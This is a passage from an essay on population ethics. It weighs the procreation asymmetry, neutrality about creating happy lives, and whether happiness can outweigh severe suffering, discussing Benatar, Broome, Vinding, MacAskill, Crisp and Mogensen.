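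Elizabeth Harman's simpler explanation is that we have much stronger reasons to prevent suffering than to cause good experiences. In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) objects that this doesn't explain why giving an existing person decades more happiness seems much more important than creating a new person who would have as many happy decades.

Draper accepts the whole table but denies that Jane would be better off never existing. She proposes that Jane's pain would be bad unconditionally, while Jane's pleasure has value only if Jane exists at some time. Suppose Jane's life would be very happy. Her life is better than no life by the standards that apply if she exists, because its pleasures far exceed its pains. But no life is better by the standards that apply if she never exists, because then only the pain counts. Draper sees no reason to favor either set of standards, so she concludes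 that the two outcomes can't be ranked. A miserable life is worse than no life by both sets, so the asymmetry still holds.

Draper consults both sets of standards, instead of only the standards they share, mainly because this avoids Benatar's very counterintuitive conclusion. This shows that his conclusion doesn't follow from the table alone, though it doesn't refute him. Draper limits her claim to the value that wellbeing has from a benevolent person's point of view. She thinks there are also perfectionist reasons to prefer that Jane exist, because a flourishing life brings the world a little closer to perfection, and a fun theorist would welcome that view.

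### The argument against neutrality

The British philosopher John Broome asks whether an extra happy person makes the world better, not whether existing is better for that person. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), he says he shares the intuition that adding such a person makes the world neither better nor worse, at least for a wide range of ordinary good lives. But he argues that we have to give up this intuition.

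Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a lifetime wellbeing of 5, or the same child with a wellbeing of 10, and the choice makes no difference to anyone else. If "neutral" means "equally good", then

v(no child) = v(child at 5) and v(no child) = v(child at 10),

so the child's life at 5 is as good for the world as the same life at 10. But 10 is better for the child and no worse for anyone else, so it must be better. At most one level of wellbeing can be neutral in this sense. If that level is 5, a life at 10 improves the world and a life at 3 makes it worse, which is not what Narveson had in mind.

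A defender of neutrality can reply that two options may be neither better nor worse than each other without being equally good. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Neither choice seems better, but they aren't exactly equal, because a slightly more comfortable boat to Britain wouldn't make joining the better choice. If having no child compares in this way with both having a child at 5 and having one at 10, having the child at 10 can still be better than having the child at 5.

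Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz, 2009) illustrates the objection with three small worlds, in which wellbeing levels of 1 and 3 are both neutral for a new person.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| Poor Cain | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Equal is better than Poor Cain, since Cain gains 2, Eve loses only 1, and everyone ends up equally well off. Poor Cain is not worse than Couple, because it only adds a person at a neutral level, so Equal is not worse than Couple either. But Equal differs from Couple only in that Eve is worse off and Cain exists. A bad change plus a neutral one should make things worse, yet here adding Cain offsets Eve's loss.

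Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change how many people are ever born. Most of us ignore the effect on births because we assume it is neutral. If neutrality is greedy, that effect could cancel out the badness of all the deaths, and global warming might not be bad overall, a conclusion Broome calls absurd.

Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" has two meanings. A change that leaves the value of the world exactly as it was shouldn't cancel anything. But adding a person is neutral only in the sense that it makes the world neither better nor worse, and such a change can cancel a loss. Similarly, Sartre's student, torn between patriotism and love for his mother, could lose his luggage on the way to Britain and it still wouldn't be clear that he should have stayed at home. Adding a person involves no such conflict, but Rabinowicz explains its neutrality by suggesting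 that one thing is better than another only if we are required to prefer it. If we may prefer a world with Cain and may also prefer one without him, neither is better. This is close to Narveson's remark that the size of the population one likes is "purely a matter of taste".

Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own theory leaves big changes just as hard to judge. Broome thinks a world's value is the sum of each person's wellbeing minus a single neutral level, *n*, whose exact value is vague. Compare a world of two people, at 30 and 40, with a world of 102 people, all at 3. If *n* is 1, the larger world is better, with a value of 204 against 68. If *n* is 3, it is worse, with a value of 0 against 64. If both values of *n* are acceptable, it is indeterminate which world is better.

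So Rabinowicz makes neutrality coherent, but his version doesn't let anyone leave future people out of the calculation. Being neutral about happy lives does not by itself justify ranking the rich future below the empty one on the grounds that its happy people count for nothing and its people in agony count against it. The reason is a third possibility, a drab future in which the same people all have lives barely worth living. By neutrality, the drab future is not worse than the empty one. If the rich future is better than the drab one, then it isn't worse than the empty one either. Only someone who thinks the agony makes the rich future no better than the drab one can reject this conclusion, which is a claim about whether happiness can outweigh suffering.

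Broome suggests that neutrality may still hold as a claim about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by remaining childless. That is probably much of what people mean when they agree with Narveson. On this view, though, the world would still have been better with the child in it.

### Vinding's exchanges with MacAskill and Chappell

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that creating happy people is good. In his view, any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good argument that it is good to create a flourishing one. He also finds it intuitive that when happy children grow up to have lives full of love and accomplishment, their existence makes the world at least a little better, even apart from what they do for others.

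Vinding thinks the first claim is much too strong. He argues that suffering is a problem for someone, while an absent pleasure is a problem only if someone is deprived of it, so an argument can support one conclusion without supporting the other. He also objects that the children in the example already exist, which makes it easy to confuse starting their lives with continuing them. Vinding, once a classical utilitarian, describes in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022) how a similar confusion misled him. He had reasoned that if death is bad because it means less sentient life, then failing to create a happy person must be just as bad. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, neither of which happens to someone who never exists.

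The objection to MacAskill's example is fair, but the example can easily be changed to a woman who will be born in 2150, live happily and die content at ninety. Many people will still think the world is a little better because she existed. Vinding can reply that they are thinking of what she did for her friends, which explains some of the example's appeal but perhaps not all of it.

MacAskill replied that Vinding had overlooked most of his case, since much of the chapter argues against neutrality. One of his examples, recounted by Wolfendale (2022) in *practical reasoning*, has the same structure as Broome's. A couple are thinking of having a child, but the mother has a vitamin deficiency, and a child conceived too soon would have migraines. It is surely better to wait for the child without migraines, but it couldn't be if having either child were exactly as good as having none.

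Vinding answers that this shows only that one child would be better to have than the other. Someone can accept that and still think it would be better, for its own sake, to have neither. For example, having no child could have a value of 0, having the healthy child −1 and having the child with migraines −2. This ranking is consistent, and it also lets Vinding avoid Broome's argument, but only because he isn't neutral about happy lives. On his version of the asymmetry, a new life is at best neutral, and every actual life includes some disappointment and pain. Having an ordinary happy child therefore makes the world slightly worse, unless the child's effects on others make up for it. Few people who like Narveson's slogan would agree with that.

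In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2017) starts from the claim that it is good for "awesome lives" to come into existence, meaning lives of very high quality by whatever standard one accepts. He suspects that people deny this mainly because they fear it would oblige them to have children. Creating an awesome life takes an enormous investment, while refraining from creating a miserable one takes none, which could explain why only the second seems to be a duty.

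To set aside the sacrifices involved in creating people, Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in some distant, inaccessible realm unless you pick and eat an apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, Vinding asks whether the colonists will suffer. If they will experience heartbreak, failure and death, he argues, eating the apple prevents all of that and leaves nobody worse off. If they won't, the example has little bearing on whether to have children in the real world. He adds that awesome lives may seem good because we imagine them benefiting other people, and that they would seem less good if each person lived alone in a simulation.

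Vinding's point about children today is reasonable, but the debate about the far future concerns lives without heartbreak or early death, and Pearce hopes for a whole civilisation of them. Vinding has to say that creating such lives adds nothing at all. The apple example seems to favor Chappell here, because plenty of people would skip a snack for the sake of a happy colony they could never visit. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell argues that neutrality makes utopia no better a prospect than a barren, lifeless rock. Knutsson and Vinding would accept this calmly, since they see nothing bad about a lifeless world.

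It isn't clear how many people accept the asymmetry. Dean Spears ran survey experiments in which nearly three quarters of participants counted the prospect of a good life as a reason to create a child. In *Reply to Aaron* (2022), Spears adds that people who make decisions more reflectively were more likely to reject the asymmetry. Aaron, in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (2022), argues that the study's design doesn't support this reading of the answers. Even if Spears is right about what people think, those people could be wrong. Benatar grants that some people say they want a child for the child's own sake, but he expects them to find the idea odd on reflection. Spears's result about reflective people, if it holds up, is evidence against that expectation.

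### Good, but not missed

Vinding defends the asymmetry and also thinks that nothing has positive final value, but the first view doesn't require the second. A person can think that pleasure is good in itself and still deny that its absence is bad when there is nobody to miss it. Roberts (2025) defends such a position, which she calls restricted neutrality, in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. She thinks that human extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist.

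Doing the best for people can include giving them joy. Mira, the mathematician whose friends have all taken the contentment pill, already exists. So someone with Roberts's view, unlike a tranquilist who counts only experiences, can say she would lose something important by taking the pill too.

The sample futures show the same difference. Suppose the same ten billion people will exist whether we choose the calm future or the rich one. On the hedonist's invented figures, 9,999,990,000 people are each better off by 4 in the rich future and ten thousand are each worse off by 1,001, for a net gain of about 40 billion. Someone who accepts the asymmetry and weighs pleasure and pain equally should therefore choose the rich future, while an absolute negative utilitarian should choose the calm one.

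In practice the two futures would not have the same people, because almost any policy that lasts for generations changes who meets whom and which children they have. Draper can't rank two futures with entirely different inhabitants by what is good for the people in them, as long as all their lives are worth living. She would have to appeal to her perfectionist reasons to prefer operas and voyages to a million years of quiet suppers.

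The ranking can change if the alternative to the rich future is an empty one, with no people. On the simplest version of the asymmetry, happy lives add no value to a future and miserable lives make it worse. Someone who holds this view may choose the rich future over the calm one but will rank the rich future below the empty one, even without giving suffering extra weight. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, but thinks new happy lives add value, ranks the rich future above the empty one.

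## Can happiness outweigh severe suffering?

Anyone who thinks that the joys of the rich future make up for its agony has taken a position on two separate questions. One is how intense pains and pleasures can be. This is a question about minds, and better measurements or engineering might answer it. The other is how much a pain should count against an equally intense pleasure, which is a question about value. People easily confuse the two. Suppose a man refuses a minute of torture in exchange for a happy year. He may think that torture is vastly more intense than happiness, or that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness, and we can't tell which from his refusal.

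The score given to agony is multiplied by the weight given to suffering. If agony scores −1,000, as in the hedonist's table, suffering needs a weight of about 5,000 to make the rich future worse than an empty one. At −1,000,000, a weight of just over five is enough.

### Why pain is easier to produce than pleasure

In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky compares a kick in the testicles, which a novice can deliver in seconds, with an equally intense sexual pleasure, which he expects would take a skilled lover hours. He also looked up the instruments that interrogators used on accused witches, and concluded that there is no ordinary way to make people feel as good as those instruments made them hurt. In experiments, losing fifty dollars or a coffee mug hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining it pleases, but he thinks the gap between sex and torture is much larger. In Reducing Suffering's *Are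 Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Brian Tomasik similarly says that most of us would not accept torture in exchange for any single happy event of the same length.

Evolution may explain the imbalance. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an animal can lose its chances of reproducing much faster than it can gain them. A few moments in a fire can deprive it of all its future offspring. No meal is that urgent, because starving takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. If feelings are as intense as they need to be to drive behaviour, we should expect evolution to have made the worst pains stronger, second for second, than the best pleasures. Evolution also limited pleasure. People stop enjoying food when they are full, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other rewards.

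Engineers designing a mind from scratch would not have to copy this arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that engineers could make pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are punishing, or create bliss that no human brain could feel. They could also create misery worse than any human has felt.

So the pleasures that humans have felt are poor evidence of how good experiences could become. But it doesn't follow that the best possible pleasure would match the worst possible pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection”* notes that on some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, so no greater pleasure could be engineered. This will persuade only people who already find something like tranquilism plausible. Yudkowsky raises a difficulty for everyone else. A torture victim will do anything to make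 the pain stop, so someone feeling an equally intense pleasure would presumably do anything to make it continue. He wonders whether it would really be the same pleasure if someone could feel it and calmly walk away. If nobody could walk away, it would look a lot like addiction.

Earlier, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman compared hedonium with "dolorium", matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible per unit of energy. By default, he expects them to be equally efficient. If they are, a civilisation that spent 90% of its energy on hedonium and 10% on dolorium would produce nine times as much pleasure as pain.

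In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. He asks whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear or a unit of pride, a question nobody could answer without defining the units. One proposal is to count the smallest differences that a mind can notice, but a machine built to produce as many of these as possible might not strike us as suffering especially badly. Knutsson also points out that even if a joule could produce as much pleasure as pain, pain might still reach intensities that pleasure never does. A classical utilitarian can ignore this, since only totals matter to her, but it is crucial for someone who thinks that the worst suffering is categorically worse than milder suffering.

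### What people say about their most intense experiences

Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy he found in love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought him were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote both men and doubt that either would have chosen to die a decade earlier. They still think the quotations reflect how far the best experiences surpass ordinary good ones, and they cite a survey as further evidence.

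In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) wanted to test whether people's most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as their mildest. The usual scale from 0 to 10, read literally, allows only a tenfold range. In 2019 they paid people $1.75 each on Mechanical Turk, an online platform, to recall their most intense pleasures and pains. Participants scored each experience from 0 to 10 and then said how many times as intense the most intense one was as the second most intense. The researchers discarded 13 of the 110 responses because they probably came from bots or people who weren't trying, leaving 97.

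The median answer was two for both pain and pleasure. Among the 77 people whose answers about pain were clear and consistent, at least a quarter said their worst pain was five or more times as intense as their second worst. Most people gave bigger ratios than their scores implied. For example, someone might score two pains 10 and 8, which implies a ratio of 1.25, yet call the worse one twice as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people use the scale fairly evenly up to about 8 or 9, then compress all the extremes into the remaining range.

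Getting from a ratio of two to a hundredfold range requires assuming that the gap between the top two experiences repeats further down. Six or seven doublings would be enough, but the survey doesn't show that anyone's experiences are spaced like that. The sample was small, and some participants struggled with the numbers. In each group, 12 or 13 people scored their second most intense experience above their most intense one. But the true range could also be wider than the answers suggest, because the researchers left out six answers of a hundredfold or more, and few participants are likely to have been through anything like torture.

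People compared pains with other pains and pleasures with other pleasures, which is the main limit on applying the results to the dispute about happiness and suffering. So the identical medians don't show that the worst pain is only as intense as the best pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say they would need a larger sample to look for a difference between the two.

### How much weight people give to suffering

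Other researchers have asked people to trade happiness against suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, the button would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in another, ten people a minute each. Nobody would press it. When the researchers asked how much pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800 minutes. In the version with more people, all but one participant said that no number would be enough.

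These answers may have little to do with how bad pain is. Many people think it is wrong to hurt a stranger for somebody else's enjoyment, even if the result would be better overall. A trade within one life avoids this problem. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering to add happy years to their lives. About 45% said no number of years would be enough. Fear may explain some of the refusals, since it is easier to dread a minute of agony than to look forward to an extra decade in old age.

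Caviola and colleagues asked about whole populations instead, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, people thought a population needed more happy than unhappy members to be good overall, which suggests they give suffering extra weight. But they thought adding one happy person to the world was about as good as adding an equally unhappy person was bad.

The wording of the question may explain the mismatch. Reinstein commissioned two evaluations of the study from outside experts, which he reports in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*. One of the experts, Stijn Bruers, notes that the researchers asked how many happy people would make a world positive, but not how many unhappy people would make it negative. Suppose someone weighs happiness and suffering equally, but thinks a world is neither good nor bad if 40% to 60% of its people are happy. If asked when the world becomes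 positive, she would say 60%, which would suggest that she gives suffering one and a half times the weight of happiness. She would also say that it becomes negative at 40%, but that answer would suggest she gives happiness the extra weight.

The other evaluator, who is anonymous, doubts that the answers express settled moral views. In one experiment, only 35% of participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness, and only 26% could do so for unhappiness. Participants also thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, though they cared more about totals after the researchers prompted them to reflect. The evaluator also objects to reporting an average as what "people believe". If half of a group weighs suffering equally with happiness and the other half refuses every trade, no average describes anyone in the group. Reinstein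 searched for follow-up studies and found none.

There is some evidence that people on average give suffering more weight than happiness, but it is too weak to show how much more. The refusals are harder to dismiss because they occur even when people are thinking only about their own lives.

### A future that breaks even at nine

In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill says that bads such as suffering should get somewhat more weight than goods such as happiness, but not vastly more. His personal estimate is about 4 to 10 times as much weight, which he reached in unpublished draft work by allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. Because the range is a compromise between views, someone who is confident in one of them has no reason to adopt it.

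Suppose a future contains 90 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering, all equally intense. If suffering has a weight of *w*, the future is worth 90 − 10*w*. At a weight of 4 it is worth 50, at 9 it is worth 0, and at 10 it is worth −10. MacAskill's range includes all three weights, so a person who shares his uncertainty can't tell whether this future would be better than extinction, even if she knows exactly what it contains.

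More generally, if a fraction *s* of all the experience in a future is suffering, the future breaks even at

*w* = (1 − *s*) / *s*

At a weight of 4, a future breaks even when suffering makes up 20% of its total, and at a weight of 10, when it makes up about 9%. So a future with more than 20% suffering is worse than nothing at every weight in MacAskill's range, and one with less than 9% is better than nothing. On the hedonist's figures, agony makes up only about 0.02% of the rich future's total, well below 9%.

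*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes two ratios. A person's goods-to-bads ratio is the amount of good she thinks it takes to balance a unit of bad. The other is the ratio of bads to goods she expects the future to contain. If their product is below 1, she should expect the future to be good on balance. Suppose Carla and Dev both think it takes nine units of happiness to balance one of suffering. Carla expects one unit of suffering for every twenty of happiness, so her product is 9/20. Dev expects one for every five, so his is 9/5. They disagree about whether the future will be good on balance, but they share the same values, so only evidence about the future could settle their disagreement.

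### An hour of torture

People who believe in a lexical threshold think that no weight, however large, can capture how bad some suffering is. Crisp defends this as a reasonable view in *Pessimism about the Future*, using the example of torture by electric shock. One man tortured this way in a Chechen prison said it felt as if his torturers were breaking every bone in his body at once. Victims also feel terror, humiliation and despair, and torturers sometimes wait for them to regain consciousness and start again. Crisp sets his threshold at an hour of this. It seems to him as reasonable to claim that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance that hour as to claim that some amount could.

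He thinks the same of knowledge, friendship, achievement, great art and natural beauty, even in combination with pleasure. If he is right, fun theory's longer list of goods doesn't help, because the operas and voyages of the rich future couldn't make up for the agony of the ten thousand any more than simple pleasure could.

Such gaps in value are familiar from other cases. Some people think that reading a Jane Austen novel is worth more than any number of cold lemonades on hot days, and some think that a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore hangnail. If such gaps can exist between two goods and between two bads, Crisp sees no reason to rule out a bad that no amount of good can outweigh. He thinks this kind of gap may be even more plausible because pain and pleasure are so different.

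Most people who accept or reject the threshold have never been tortured. Crisp recalls Plato's argument that a philosopher can best judge between the pleasures of thought and other pleasures because he has experienced both. By the same reasoning, the best judges of torture are its victims, and Crisp suggests that more of them might accept the threshold, though he hasn't tested this. But even victims may forget how bad it was. Harriet Martineau, who suffered excruciating pain from a tumour, wrote that once an attack had passed she could no more imagine the pain than a healthy person could.

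This is a good reason to distrust a comfortable person's claim that torture can't be *that* bad, but it is less clearly a reason to accept a threshold. People may forget ecstasy just as completely, and someone being tortured is no better placed to judge the value of a million happy years than a happy person is to judge the torture. The testimony most directly supports the claim that the pain is far more intense than outsiders imagine, and a very large number on the scale of intensity could express that.

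### The argument from slightly milder pains

The best-known objection to thresholds proceeds by small steps. It starts with one person who endures an hour of electric shocks. It seems worse for a thousand people to each endure an hour at a very slightly lower voltage, and worse still for a million people to each endure an hour at a voltage slightly lower than that. The steps continue until an enormous number of people each have an hour of pain from a hangnail. If every stage is worse than the one before, then the hangnail pain, taken together, is worse than one person's hour of electric shocks.

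Happiness can surely outweigh sore fingers, for example if everyone who has one also gets a wonderful day. Any happiness that outweighs them must also outweigh the torture, since the torture is less bad. So no threshold exists. A defender of the threshold has to say that at least one step fails, so that a minute drop in voltage turns suffering that nothing can outweigh into suffering that can be outweighed.

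Crisp's answer draws on the philosopher James Griffin, who imagined a similar series from a life with great Dutch paintings to one with only kitsch. Griffin would swap some great paintings for more years with slightly lesser ones, but he would refuse any swap that meant losing the appreciation of beauty altogether. Pain likewise changes in kind as it gets worse. Electric torture is agonising in a way that a sore hangnail is not, so the defender can say that nothing can compensate for the torture because it involves agony.

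Crisp compares agony with baldness. We know that a man with a smooth head is bald and that a man with a full head of hair is not, even if we don't know how many hairs mark the boundary. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands the exact voltage at which agony begins, but it is less good at explaining why so much depends on that boundary. It matters little whether we call a borderline man bald, but the boundary of agony separates pains that some finite amount of joy could outweigh from pains that no finite amount could.

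A defender could also question the intuition behind each step. With a hundred steps and a thousand times as many people at each, the series ends with 10^300 people, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can picture that many sore fingers. Doubling the number at each step instead would give about 10^30 people, but then it is less obvious that every stage is worse than the last.

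Another option is that each additional mild pain adds less badness than the one before, so that no number of them is as bad as torture. The problem is that the badness of one more sore finger would then depend on how many other people have had one, including people on distant planets and in ancient Egypt. Parfit made fun of views like this by saying that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

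Crisp discusses another problem, which arises if the hour of torture is divided up. Crisp thinks it would be reasonable to die painlessly now rather than endure an hour of torture and then live happily for as long as you like. But if the torture were spread over that long life as 3,600 separate seconds, perhaps one every few centuries, it would seem absurd to die to avoid them, even though they add up to the same hour.

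He offers the defender two replies. She can insist that the scattered seconds are as bad as the hour, and that we underrate them because we think about them one at a time. Or she can say that torture consists partly of dreading the next few minutes and despairing of rescue, which nobody can do in a single second. The second reply is much more believable, but it changes the view. It now says that no happiness can outweigh a terrible episode in somebody's life, rather than a quantity of pain, so a mind that felt only isolated flashes of agony might fall below the threshold.

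A threshold set at torture is still easier to combine with fun theory than stricter negative utilitarian views are. Nobody is tortured on Yudkowsky's path of courage, so someone who accepts Crisp's threshold could welcome that future. She would reject the rich future if its agony is as bad as torture, even with one sufferer instead of ten thousand.

### Crisp's asteroid

Crisp asks whether it would be bad if a huge asteroid destroyed all sentient life on Earth and made it impossible for such life to evolve again. An optimist thinks it would be very bad, because the good in the future would outweigh the suffering. An agnostic thinks we can't tell. A pessimist thinks the collision would be good overall. Crisp argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two views, though he doesn't claim it is true.

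His main premise is the threshold, the claim that nothing can outweigh an hour of torture. If the asteroid misses, somebody will certainly be tortured for an hour, so on this premise the future of life on Earth will be bad on balance. The pessimist therefore doesn't have to predict how much happiness the next billion years will bring, or deny Parfit's hope that our descendants will one day abolish suffering, because the torture that happens before then would be enough to make the future bad.

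Few people could bring themselves to let the asteroid hit. Crisp suspects that this is partly status quo bias. To test this, he asks whether you would prevent a world from coming into being if it would contain billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. People who would hesitate to let such a world begin have some reason to reconsider their certainty about saving this one. He also suggests, without recommending it, that a pessimist who cared about other planets might want to develop probes to destroy life there. In a footnote, he acknowledges the puzzle of why, if pessimism were true and advanced civilisations tended to discover moral truths, none of them has wiped us out already.

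Crisp says that counterintuitive implications alone don't count against a principle, and that critics have to give general reasons for rejecting it. But his own premise rests on a judgment about a particular case, the hour of torture. If that judgment deserves weight, so does the judgment that it would be terrible to let the asteroid hit. An optimist can reasonably be more confident in the second judgment and conclude that something can outweigh the hour of torture.

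Crisp acknowledges the reverse possibility, that some experience is so good that it can outweigh any amount of badness. He finds this less plausible than his threshold for torture, but he says that an optimism based on it would be no less reasonable than his pessimism. He also treats the chance that our descendants will discover unimaginable goods as cancelled by the chance that they will discover unimaginable bads. These concessions fit his modest conclusion, but a reader who takes both possibilities seriously has more reason to be agnostic than pessimistic.

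### Mogensen's argument from slightly bad lives

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) also derives a threshold, but from premises about other comparisons rather than from an intuition about torture and happiness. He doesn't endorse the result, but wants to find out what people must give up to avoid it. His argument is about whole lives. It compares tortured lives with slightly bad ones, meaning lives that are only just not worth living, and has two main premises.

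- *The torture premise*: some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
- *The outweighing premise*: however many good lives we add to a population, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes things worse overall.

Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that the ranking of two groups doesn't depend on who else exists.

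The first half of the proof shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than two million, three no worse than three million, and ten billion no worse than ten thousand trillion. That last claim contradicts the torture premise.

For the second half, take any population X and any number of good lives Y. Let B be a slightly bad life and T a tortured one, and read ">" as "is better than". By the outweighing premise, there is some number *n* for which

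X > X + Y + *n*B

One tortured life is worse than *n* slightly bad ones, so

X + Y + *n*B > X + Y + T

It follows that X is better than X + Y + T, so adding a single tortured life makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives are added with it.

Some philosophers think we already believe that happiness can't outweigh severe suffering. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a beautiful city depends on the misery of one child locked in a room, and a few citizens leave when they find out. Many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen, much like Ord, attributes this sympathy to the wrong done to the child, and notes that walking away does nothing to help her. He then imagines a version in which she lives in a far-off country and Omelas doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy the city. His reaction to this version is different,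 though Jamie Mayerfeld says that his own doesn't change when he considers a similar story.

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with the conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since some future person will almost certainly have a tortured life. A defender could set the threshold for such a life so low that perhaps nobody will ever live one. She could also say that people have duties to preserve humanity regardless of which outcome is better, but neither reply shows that survival would be good.

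Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations doesn't help much. It blocks the first half of the proof, but ten billion tortured lives would still be too many for any number of good lives to outweigh. By one estimate, 10^28 people are yet to live. If each had a one in a billion billion chance of a tortured life, we should expect ten billion such lives.

The more promising replies reject one of the main premises. A total utilitarian would reject the torture premise and say that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. This sounds terrible, but the argument from slightly milder pains supports it by moving in small steps from a few tortured people to a vast number whose lives are only slightly bad. Anyone who found that argument convincing has no good reason to accept Mogensen's torture premise.

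A fun theorist might prefer to reject the outweighing premise. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep things such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. To compare two populations, we add up the deep scores first and use the trivial ones only to break a tie. If a great life scores (3, 0), a slightly bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−100, 0), then one great life is worth having alongside any number of slightly bad ones, and 34 great lives outweigh a tortured one. Torture is very bad on this theory, but happiness can outweigh it if the happiness comes from lives that score well on deep things.

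The theory has large practical consequences, because most animals with feelings have short and simple lives. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007 and slaughtered them at four to eight weeks old. A single cod can leave a million young, almost all of which die early. If these lives are slightly bad and the outweighing premise is true, there could be enough of them to make the world bad on balance today. The best human lives might outweigh all of them, however many there are, if the premise is false. Many people will find that far too convenient for humans. The theory also needs a point at which trivial goods and bads become deep ones, so an opponent can use the argument from small steps against it too.

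## Would life in a world without problems stay worth living?

Anyone who weighs joy against suffering assumes that a future could contain one without the other. Some people doubt this because they think joy depends on hardship, so a civilisation that abolished suffering would also lose most of its joy. If they are right, Pearce's world of lifelong wellbeing could never exist, and the calm future may be about as good as a painless life can get. Other critics accept that people could be happy without suffering, but expect them to eventually get bored or feel useless.

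### Happiness as relief

George Orwell raised the first doubt in a Christmas essay for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, signed John Freeman (1943). He noticed that preachers can terrify a congregation with hell but fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven. He also noticed that people's idea of paradise depends on what they lack, and he compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. People who worked too hard pictured heaven as endless rest, and medieval songs praised spring because it brought green vegetables and fresh meat after months of salt pork.

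Most of Orwell's evidence is about writing, though. He says that people seem unable to describe happiness except by contrast, and adds only that "perhaps" they cannot imagine it either. A couple can be content for forty years even if their life would make a dull novel. Orwell also wanted a world in which a child with a tuberculous leg, like Dickens's Tiny Tim, would be unthinkable, not one that kept hardship for the sake of happiness. He suggested that socialists should aim at human brotherhood and treat happiness as a by-product.

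The stronger claim is that people can't *be* happy without something bad to compare their happiness with. People born unable to feel physical pain provide a partial test. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) reports on examinations of and interviews with five such adults, four of them from one extended family. All five felt the normal range of emotions, including painful ones. Three had lost the tip of the tongue in childhood, all had lost the ends of fingers or toes after minor injuries became infected, and one had lost a leg below the knee. So people who feel little or no physical pain can still have a normal emotional life. But these five have felt emotional pain, so they can't show what a life without any suffering would be like.

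The case of a woman in Scotland suggests that happiness doesn't need a background of pain and fear. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that at 66 she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. She often noticed burns only after smelling her own flesh burning, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The paper describes her as talkative, happy and optimistic, and she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

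But she is only one person, and her cheerfulness may have a chemical cause. Her blood contains unusually high levels of anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis and plays a part in pain, anxiety and depression. Her case is therefore weak evidence that painlessness brings happiness. It is still somewhat encouraging for Pearce, because he wants to change people's biology.

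Evidence about good fortune gives Orwell more support. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the idea of the hedonic treadmill in 1971. In a passage that *The hedonic treadmill dilemma* quotes, they wrote that it condemns people "to seek new levels of stimulation merely to maintain old levels of subjective pleasure". The lottery winners who ended up no happier than average fit this description. Yet they didn't end up less happy than average either. Getting used to good fortune stops it from raising happiness for long, but that doesn't make happiness depend on misfortune. Yudkowsky also mentions twin studies that attribute up to 80% of the differences in people's happiness to their genes, which leaves little room for how much hardship each person has known. (Everyone in those studies had presumably known some.)

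People can also compare a good thing with a slightly less good one. On Pearce's proposal, someone whose moods range from 70 to 100 still has better and worse days. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could go further and change brains so that people who have never starved enjoy every roast goose as much as a starving person would. He points out that people need not lose their boredom, because someone can enjoy an old pleasure as much as ever and still look for new ones. Nobody has built such a brain, but on the present evidence, the claim that joy requires suffering looks weak.

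### The tedium of living forever

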